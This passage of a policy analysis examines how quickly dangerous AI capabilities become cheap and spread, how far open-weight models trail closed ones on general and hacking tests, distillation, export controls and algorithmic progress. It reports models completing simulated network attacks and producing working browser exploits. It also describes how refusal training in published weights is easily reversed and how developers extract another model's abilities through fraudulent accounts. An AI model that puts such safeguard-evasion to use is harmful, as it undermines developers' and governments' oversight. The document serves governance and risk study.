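The lead time may be shorter in practice because developers do not always notice a dangerous capability at once. Pilz and colleagues warn that some may become apparent only after a model is in wide use. Some dangerous models may also be cheap to train from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, a language model from the same year. If a model of that size could help someone design a biological weapon, many developers could already afford to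 train it, and there would be no lead time.

### Lead time and the speed of legislation

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a government can take to respond. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models had to comply from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce their duties until 2 August 2026, 5.3 years after the proposal. That figure excludes the time officials spent drafting the proposal.

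In the table, only a developer with $10,000 when a is 3 would have to wait longer than 5.3 years, the time the AI Act took. At that rate, a law that took as long would arrive in time only for developers with less than about $50,000. That limit falls to about $80 if a is 10, and to less than a cent if a is 60. For the law to arrive before developers with $1 million could afford the capability, a would have to be below about 1.7.

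Governments can act faster when they do not need a major new law. The National Institutes of Health adopted interim rules for recombinant DNA seven months after scientists called for a pause, and the US government revised its supercomputer controls in about 11 months. Both would have been quick enough for the million-dollar developer even if a were 60, though the supercomputer revision by only about a month.

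The European Union has also moved faster when amending the AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* dates the proposed amendments to November 2025. From 2 December 2026, they ban AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But they postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Act was first proposed.

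Regulators are therefore more likely to be able to act on a warning if they already have the legal powers. The Commission can now demand access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce risks, or ask for a model's withdrawal. It still needs enough staff to supervise everyone the law covers. Lawfare cites a recommendation that the AI Office, the Commission unit responsible, have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

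Falling costs will add to regulators' work under the EU AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. As chips get cheaper, more developers can train models above a fixed threshold. More efficient methods also let developers build capable models without reaching it.

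A threshold defined relative to the largest training run so far would cover a manageable number of models, with a median forecast of 14 to 16 new ones a year. But the threshold would rise with the frontier, exempting developers who later reproduced a dangerous capability more cheaply. Such a rule would therefore handle the performance effect much better than the access effect.

### Growing budgets and performance ceilings

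In reality, the largest developers have rapidly increased their spending, which lengthens the warning because they discover capabilities sooner. Their extra spending does not change when a developer with $1 million can afford a capability, unless it also pays for improvements that others can use. A leader with $1 billion can train the model while it still costs ten times as much as in the example. If a is 3, that is 1.6 years earlier, so the lead time grows from 3.2 to 4.8 years.

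Growth in the smaller developer's budget has the opposite effect. If that budget doubles every two years, the original 3.2 years shrinks to 2.6.

Higher spending does not necessarily keep the leaders far ahead for good. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer who always spends $1,000 with one whose spending starts there and grows about 3.6 times a year. They measure the difference in loss, a model's average error in predicting text:

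Gap = A × [(a × h)^t × C₀]^(−α) − A × [(a × h × g)^t × C₀]^(−α)

C₀ is the compute both start with, g is the yearly growth in the larger budget, and A and α describe how loss falls as compute rises. The gap widens at first and then narrows, because each further multiplication of compute removes less error. With the main figures (a = 2.8, h = 1.4, α = 0.155), the gap is widest after about 3.3 years. With an older estimate of α, it is widest after about ten years.

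Whether the gap closes also depends on what one measures. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that it eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, provided the smaller developer's effective compute keeps growing exponentially. It can persist or widen on measures without a limit. Suppose one model gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time and another 99.99 per cent. Their accuracy differs by only about one percentage point. But if a single mistake ruins the task, the number of steps each can complete half the time is very different:

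Less accurate model: ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) = 69 steps

More accurate model: ln(0.5) / ln(0.9999) = 6,931 steps

Some dangers depend mostly on whether a model reaches a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. Once a cheap model reaches that level, the leading model's advantage matters little. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that limiting a rival's compute can only delay such a capability. Other dangers, such as the number of targets an attacker can hit or the speed of an attack, have no obvious ceiling. Supervising the largest developers would remain useful against these for longer.

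A performance ceiling can make the spread of a capability harder to manage, even though it does not change the time in the formula. Pilz and colleagues hope that leading developers can use their better models to defend against weaker ones. Near a ceiling, the leaders lose most of that advantage, although they can still run more copies. Even a large advantage may not help if attack is much easier than defence. For instance, a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one.

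### Secret methods, data and skill

The leaders also keep some of their best methods secret, which slows everyone else and lengthens the warning time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that proprietary and shared advances contribute equally to the efficiency gains behind smaller, cheaper models. As a rough illustration, suppose methods improve tenfold a year and a small developer gets only the shared half of that gain. Because gains multiply, the small developer's methods improve by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, each year. The million-dollar developer would then wait 3.1 years instead of 1.7.

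Even published methods may help large developers more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared older and newer methods by training small models. It estimates that improvements between 2012 and 2023 reduced the compute needed at small scales by less than a factor of 100, compared with an earlier overall estimate of 22,000. A hundredfold gain over 11 years is about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, the million-dollar developer would wait six years, longer than the AI Act took.

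But that developer probably would not face such a slow rate. At the hardware price assumed in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, $1 million buys about 10^23 FLOP, while the experiments used at most about 10^18. The delay should therefore be greatest for people with very little money.

The size of the effect is also disputed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for a similar effect in data on existing models and found it negligible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favoured large training runs, but suggests that a long-term limit on compute might lead developers to find methods better suited to small runs. Export controls on chips, which are meant to slow the spread of capabilities, could then eventually speed it up.

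Besides money for the final training run, a developer also needs good data and skilled researchers, who have to run many experiments first. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training. If experiments took four-fifths of a $1 million budget, only $200,000 would remain for the final run. That would add 1.1 years to the wait if a is 3, but only about four months if a is 60.

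### Copied and published models

Smaller developers can save much of this effort by training on the outputs of a stronger model, which is often called distillation. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for a broad set of abilities several times over, and by much more for narrow ones. If a is 3, a fivefold saving would shorten the wait by 1.1 years, cancelling the delay from experiments in the previous example. If a is 60, the same adjustment would partly double count the saving, because the estimate of 60 already includes models trained on other models' outputs.

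Leading developers can make distillation harder by restricting access to their best models. A follower needs time as well as money. A small academic team took seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, and a large training run can take about three months. When costs fall very fast, these delays may matter more than the price.

People can also use a capability without training a model themselves. If they use it through a developer's servers, the government still has a company to supervise, but once the weights are public, the cost of training no longer limits who has the capability.

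AISI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, which is shorter than the million-dollar developer's wait at any of the three rates. For a capability that reaches open-weight models this quickly, a forecast based on falling training costs would overestimate how much time remains. The formula is more useful for capabilities that every leading developer keeps closed and secure.

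## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model reaching the same level. It measures how long a capability stays on its developers' servers before anyone can download it. Estimates from 2026 range from about two to ten months, depending on the test and how researchers calculate the lag.

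### How to measure a lag

Researchers measure the lag by choosing a score on a test and counting the days between the first closed model reaching it and the first open-weight model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such scores on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 passed them on 20 January 2025, 130 days later.

This method measures only past lags. A government would rather know when today's best closed model will have an open equivalent, but nobody can measure that until it happens. If closed models have just made an unusually large jump, the published lag will not reflect it.

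The lag also changes over time, falling when a better open-weight model comes out and then growing by one day every day until the next one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind. The previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in late July. If no better open model appeared in between, the lag had grown to about 190 days by the time K3.1 Pro replaced it, so an estimate made the day before that release would have been about three times as large as one made on the day.

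### General tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single score. In October 2025, it put the average lag of open-weight models at about three months. Edwards and Emberson (*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, 2026) repeated the measurement in May 2026 and found that the lag had averaged four months since January.

A one-month increase in the estimated lag is weak evidence that the gap is widening. The data Epoch AI published with the second estimate gives Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of GPT-5, released the previous August, and GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6. The errors for different models are probably related, so the average lag is more certain than this range suggests, but perhaps not to within a month.

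Epoch AI also gives the gap in points, about 7 in 2025 and 8 in 2026, but the two estimates are safer to compare in months because the point scale changed between them. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were about 6 points apart in the first dataset and less than 3 apart in the second.

Researchers who compared models on 17 benchmarks in 2026 found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed ones on the nine public tests, whose questions anyone can read, and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones. They set thresholds on each test, usually every 5 percentage points, and recorded when closed and open models first passed them, which gave about 110 data points. On both kinds of test, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since.

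Raschka uses another combined score and measures how many days each open-weight model came after the first publicly available closed model to match its score. His figures for major releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, and Amazon's Ergo 175 days in December 2026.

### Tests of hacking skill

For its July 2026 estimate, AISI tested one dangerous capability directly by giving models 70 short cybersecurity tasks. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from 18 that a technically trained novice could solve to 8 that need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, did about as well at every level as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

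AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. The simulations also had no active defenders, so they do not show how a model would do against a well-protected company.

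The open models were cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full attempt at the simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. Measuring the lag in months leaves out this price difference, which matters if an attacker's budget limits how many targets they can try.

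Epoch AI has a separate index for hacking skill. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the score the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

| Measurement | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | To October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
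| 17 benchmarks, public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| Raschka, best open model | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka, same model | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| AISI, hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures are mixed on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figure fell between 2025 and 2026, while Epoch AI's general figure and the 17 benchmarks suggest the lag grew slightly. In all of them, it stayed under a year.

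### Tuned scores and copied answers

The lag is longer on private tests than on public ones, probably in part because developers tune models to well-known tests or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Closed developers do this too, but open developers may depend more on published scores to attract users. If so, the lag on real work is longer than public tests suggest.

Private tests can underrate Chinese open models. To keep the questions secret, testers often run these models on third-party servers, where faults can lower the scores. The true gap might therefore be smaller than 8 to 10 months.

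Distillation complicates the comparison further. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that Kimi K3 was too good for distillation to explain its performance.

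A model trained on another model's answers may do well on tasks like those it copied and worse on others. Kimi K3 had strong general scores, but NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American testing bodies, found it much weaker at hacking. In AISI's 32-step simulation, K3 did significantly worse than the leading models. NIST reports that in a separate test, K3 achieved the most serious kind of result in none of 41 attempts, while the best models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder suggested that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge and programming.

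If distillation explains much of the open models' progress, closed developers can lengthen the lag by limiting access to their best models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes new safeguards at Anthropic that make it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. A longer lag after such a change would be some evidence that distillation had helped open models keep up.

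### From a restricted model to a public file

In 2026, a restricted hacking capability became downloadable within months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulation. Its successor, Mythos 5, was also closed, and Fortune (2026) reported in July that only a few enterprises had access to it.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic unveils Mythos Preview, which completes the simulation in 3 of 10 runs |
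| 30 April | AISI reports that OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 completes it in 2 of 10 |
| June | Anthropic releases Mythos 5 to selected customers |
| 23 July | British and American testers find Kimi K3 well behind the best closed models |
| Late July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights |
| 24 October | Moonshot introduces K3.1 Pro on its own servers |
| 4 November | K3.1 Pro's weights become public |
| December | AISI finds K3.1 Pro comparable to Mythos 5 |

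AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than earlier ones. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest simulation.

K3.1 Pro's public weights came out between four and five months after Mythos 5. In July, AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, which implied that an open model would match a closed model released in June at some point between October 2026 and January 2027. AISI had warned that the estimate might not hold for the large jumps that closed models made in the spring, but it held in this case. This is only one success, but it is more convincing than a lag fitted to past data because AISI made the estimate beforehand.

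AISI tested K3.1 Pro about a month after the weights became public, so the result was a lagging indicator for anyone who wanted to stop the release. The useful warning was the closed models' performance in the spring, combined with an estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up.

Moonshot tried to limit K3.1 Pro's hacking skill by removing cybersecurity data from its training material while keeping general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The released model scored 81.0 per cent on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without these measures. It still did better than Kimi K3. Much of the skill may therefore come from general ability at programming and long tasks, which developers would want to keep.

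Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more computing in the later stages of training. K3's weights had been public since July, so another group with enough chips and skill could have attempted the same improvement. A government that judged K3 by its July test results would have underestimated what people could eventually do with it.

### What a steady lag means

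AISI concluded in December that the lag had "broadly held". A steady lag means that each new capability becomes impossible to withdraw a few months after closed models acquire it. If the July estimate still applies, an open model will match the hacking ability of a closed model released in December 2026 sometime between April and July 2027.

After a model's weights are published, the developer can no longer monitor or ban users. The model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. Releasing better safeguards later would not help either, because nobody has to install them.

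The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Kimi K3*, thought K3 was fewer months behind than earlier open models, "but the months are denser now". Raschka's figures are consistent with this. Closed models had reached a score of 323 by early June, 337 by the start of September and 368 by early December. If the leading models scored close to those marks when they came out, the frontier moved about twice as far in the second three months as in the first. Defenders with the best closed models could then have a larger advantage than before, even if they had no more time to use it.

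All these lags are measured from the release of a closed model. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the capability may have existed for longer than the lag suggests. That matters to a government trying to learn of a danger as early as possible. The published lag is the relevant one for a company that can use a closed model only after its release, provided the developer gives that company access.

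Not everyone who can download a model can run it. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, far too many for an ordinary home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. Hobbyists therefore get a capability some months after organised groups that can rent servers. This second delay gives defenders more time to prepare for attacks by amateurs, but the release remains irreversible.

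### Using the preparation time

Toner's adaptation buffer, the interval between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, helps only people who can act within it. Four to seven months is too short to make most new rules. Even the quick responses on recombinant DNA and supercomputer exports took seven and 11 months. A legislature that starts work when a closed model shows a new capability will almost certainly finish after an open-weight equivalent appears.

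Software companies can do more in that time, because they can use the strongest models to find flaws in their own programs and then release patches. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that strained emergency response teams. Lambert took the strain as a sign that the system was working, since more people were now fixing software.

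In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the patches. Companies can shorten this period of exposure by updating automatically, but hospitals with old equipment often can't.

Restricted access also gives many defenders less time to prepare than the lag suggests. During the months when Mythos 5 had no open equivalent, only its selected customers could prepare with it. Others had to rely on fixes from those customers or use weaker models. GPT-5.5 helped somewhat, since it nearly matched Mythos Preview within a month. But Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) treated GPT-5.5's arrival as a sign that the defenders' head start was disappearing. A second closed model at the same level gives more defenders a capable tool but also gives attackers another service they might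 manage to misuse.

### The dispute over open release

Open weights have benefits that a hosted service cannot fully match. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to another company, adapt it to its own needs, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Scientists can study the weights directly, and AISI uses them for some of its safety research.

Defenders use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated because criminals can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both could be right, since Delangue's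 argument fits a technology company with skilled staff much better than a hospital.

Tiered release is a compromise in which a developer widens access in steps and stops if tests reveal a serious danger. Anthropic's selected customers for Mythos 5 were one such tier. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro on its own servers 11 days before it published the weights. Kimi K3 had a similar stage in July, and the British and American testers published their assessment during it. AISI's comparison for K3.1 Pro came too late to affect the decision to publish the weights. A hosted stage of two or three months would give testers a better chance of finishing before the weights are out, but an open developer would lose some of its appeal because models age quickly.

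How long a single developer delays a release also depends on what its competitors do. Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Under that rule, it may release weights with a dangerous cyber capability as soon as a closed model has the same capability, even if only a few companies can use that closed model. The lag could therefore shrink to almost nothing without Moonshot breaking its rule.

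### Restrictions that Washington considered

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so American officials have looked for ways to limit their use. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), relaying a report by Axios, says that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would have blocked American access to their technology without a licence. By July 2026, officials were discussing milder measures, such as security warnings and limits on government purchases. Zhou found that no Chinese open-weight developer had been listed over distillation by mid-October.

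Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that in November officials were considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, such as Airbnb's use of Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. The plan was meant to discourage companies from using these models without imposing new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. In practice, the administration had passed over a ban, though it does not appear to have announced a formal decision against one.

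A ban could have reduced American companies' dependence on Chinese models, because a company like Airbnb is easy to identify and likely to obey. It would have done little against misuse, because criminals would not comply and people abroad could keep downloading the weights.

Even if Chinese developers stopped publishing new models, the gain in time might be modest. On 3 December 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, while the best in the world, K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. If Ergo had been the best in the world, the lag would have been 84 days longer. The extra time could be valuable to software companies, but the capability would still become public.

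*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, though not on weights that are already public. Controls on chips, for instance, may slow Chinese developers' next models. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing hacking risk covers some closed models but reportedly not open ones, whose developers cannot correct a mistake after release.

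China has more direct power over Moonshot than the United States does. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. The draft cites the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and core government systems. If the final rules apply to published weights, Chinese officials could stop a release like K3.1 Pro before the weights leave Moonshot's servers.

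## How fast the cost of a given AI capability is falling

Open-weight developers can catch up within months partly because each level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. Three quantities describe this fall in cost, and people often confuse them:

- the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level
- the price of compute
- the price of using a finished model of a fixed level.

The cost of training a model depends on how much compute it needs and the price of that compute. The price of running a trained model affects how many people can use its capabilities.

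GPT-2, a language model from 2019, shows how these quantities combine. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training it. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), anyone can now use a program called nanochat to train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. The essay gives a rough breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 8 (better data) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (more efficient use of the chips) = 600

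Only the better data and algorithms reduce the number of operations. They cut it by a factor of 40 in seven years, or about 1.7 a year. Most estimates of the yearly factor for more capable models are much higher.

### Estimates from published models

The usual historical reference is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 2012 to 2023. It fitted an equation relating a model's error in predicting text to its size, training data and date, and counted improvement that size and data could not explain as progress in methods. By this measure, the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

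The equation assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI describes Parker Whitfill's objection that they did not. If developers with better methods also tend to use either more or less compute than others, the equation attributes some of the improvement to the wrong cause. Whitfill calculated that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

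Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores instead of text prediction. Few models from different years have taken the same tests, so they first put 179 models and 38 tests on a common scale. Each model got a capability, C, and each test a difficulty, D, chosen so that the gap between them best predicted the scores. They then related capability to training compute, F:

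C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that the same developer had trained in the same way. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models.

Yearly fall in compute needed = exp(0.297 / 0.168) = 5.9 times

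The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give a fall by a factor of about 4 a year, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give a factor of about 20. Allowing for statistical error, the factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50.

*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post by Barnett's colleague Aaron Scher, takes a more direct approach. For each of a series of scores on a combined test, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. He then drew a line through each list to estimate how fast the minimum compute fell between 2023 and 2025. The weighted average of these rates is a 57-fold fall a year, which he rounds to 60, and the median is 16-fold.

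The gap between those two figures comes largely from a single line. At a score of 45, the compute needed apparently fell by a factor of 30,000 a year, but that rate is based on less than seven months of data. If any single model is dropped from the line, the rate is still more than 3,000 a year. If the whole line is dropped, Scher's weights give a factor of about 25 a year. One critic told him that results this scattered showed the method was unreliable. They disagreed less about the trend. For the year to September 2026, the critic forecast a 13-fold fall and Scher a 20-fold one.

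Scher also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given capability falls roughly 40-fold a year. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between 2 and 200.

Anson Ho, who worked on both the 2024 study and the one that combined tests, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher measured how quickly followers catch up, and followers can learn from existing models. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude models trained on another model's outputs. All the estimates are also based on little data about post-training,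 the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions.

Ho himself finds the high figures hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so improvement of 10 times a year implies a millionfold gain between them, yet their designs are fairly similar. He thinks much of the gain came from better data, as Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. He thinks much of the rest came from a few methods that work better the more compute a developer has.

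### Gains that grow with scale

To test the effect of scale, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer and changed its components one at a time, for example by putting back an older way of encoding word order. They measured how much training compute the model needed to reach the same error after each change. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The separate gains since the LSTM, the main design before the transformer, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but making all the changes together gave a gain of only 7.9.

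They then trained LSTMs, early-style transformers and modern transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. Both kinds of transformer improved with compute at almost the same rate, so the refinements made since 2017 helped about as much at every size. The LSTM fell steadily further behind, needing 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

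Extending these lines to the compute of a notable 2023 model, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gives the total gain since the LSTM:

352 (early transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The gains from the transformer and from the better balance both grow with scale, and together they make up 88 per cent of the total gain, measured logarithmically. Spread over 2012 to 2023, the total gain averages about 2.1-fold a year. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over ten years.

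A company that switched to transformers in 2017 and then only bought more chips would therefore seem to improve its methods every year when compared with LSTMs, but would show no improvement when compared with its own 2017 design.

These figures come from the current version of the study, which cites work from September 2026. Earlier versions gave a larger total. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes a total gain of 21,400 when extrapolated to 2025 compute, and only 155 for a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Large developers gained more in every version, but the size of the total is uncertain. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 figure extrapolates from them across a roughly 100,000-fold increase in compute, so a small error in the slope produces a large error in the total.

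Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, also ran experiments using up to 10^19 FLOP. They combined training methods from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same period. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both from their 2019 versions to their 2025 versions cut it by a factor of 1.57 a year, less than the separate gains would suggest.

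They suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which can also learn from mediocre text. If so, progress in data would favour small developers, the opposite of what Gundlach and colleagues found for model design.

| Source | What it compares | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times |
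| Ho and colleagues | Test scores, without copied models | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16 or 57 times |
| Anson Ho's review | Judgement from all the evidence | 10 times (2 to 50) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extended to 10^22 FLOP | 2.1 times |
| Patel and Han | Experiments at 10^19 FLOP | 1.6 times |

### What this means for small, hidden clusters

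Frontier figures may overstate how quickly an unmonitored cluster becomes dangerous. Small-scale estimates of annual improvement are fairly consistent, at 1.6 times from Patel and Han, 1.7 times from nanochat's better data and algorithms, and 1.9 times from the older figure of 155-fold over eight years. At those rates, a hidden cluster with a thousandth of the compute that a dangerous model needs would take 11 to 15 years to close the gap through better methods, compared with 1.7 to 6.3 years at the rates Barnett cites.

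But these experiments were very small. At the hardware price assumed in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, 10^16 FLOP costs about ten cents. A group with $1 million can train at a larger scale than the 2023 models in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation, so it already gets the full benefit of the transformer. It would miss out only on newer methods whose advantage appears at still larger scales. The study covers no methods from after 2023, so it cannot show how many such methods exist.

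Copying from stronger models weakens the reassurance further. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from and took 3 per cent of the compute. Such estimates normally leave out the compute used to train the stronger model, which is reasonable when asking what a small group can do, because somebody else has already paid for that model.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* looked at the smallest published models that could reach a low fixed score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. Between January 2023 and March 2025, the compute needed to reach that score fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, or about 6 per year. When the study included small developers, it fell by a factor of nearly 8,000, or about 63 per year.

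The study does not separate copying from other causes, and training on similar questions may make a low score easy to reach. Even so, small developers produced the fastest fall, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they benefit little from progress. Chinese companies are a similar example at a larger scale. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, yet Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind the best closed models on AISI's short hacking tasks.

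A small group can copy an ability only after somebody else has trained a model that has it. If a treaty stopped everyone from training dangerous models, a group with a hidden cluster would have none to copy and might have to rely on the slower gains. While leading companies keep training stronger models and letting the public use them, the faster rates are a better guide. The group could therefore take much longer to become a threat under a treaty than without one.

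### Did chip prices reverse in 2026?

The price of compute falls much more slowly than the compute needed for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an Epoch AI estimate that a dollar buys 30 per cent more operations each year. Pilz and colleagues used a doubling every two years, which is equivalent to 41 per cent a year.

These are long-run trends, and 2026 was unusual. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that demand for AI chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each, still exceeded supply. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, and its compute spending was growing fourfold a year.

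In a shortage, owners can charge more for the same chip, even while manufacturers bring out better ones. So the prices of renting and buying chips may have stopped falling or even risen in 2026. But a shortage is only indirect evidence about prices, and it does not show how much they changed. One expensive year also would not show that the long-run trend had ended, because that trend depends on how fast chips improve, and prices could fall again once supply catches up.

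A temporary rise in the price of compute would also add little time for governance. If the price rose by 50 per cent in a year while the compute needed for a given model fell to a third, the cost of that compute would still halve.

Change in training cost = 1.5 / 3 = 0.5

The model would still cost half as much as the year before. The price of compute would have to triple to cancel even this slow rate of progress, and rise tenfold to cancel progress at Anson Ho's best-guess rate. A shortage might slow small developers more than higher prices would, if large companies reserved most of the supply and left too few chips to rent. That problem would not show up in advertised prices.

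### The price of using a model

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of using AI to reach a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers caused some of that fall. To isolate technical progress, the study included only open-weight models, which any company can offer, and adjusted for falling hardware prices. After these adjustments, the price still fell by a factor of about 3 a year.

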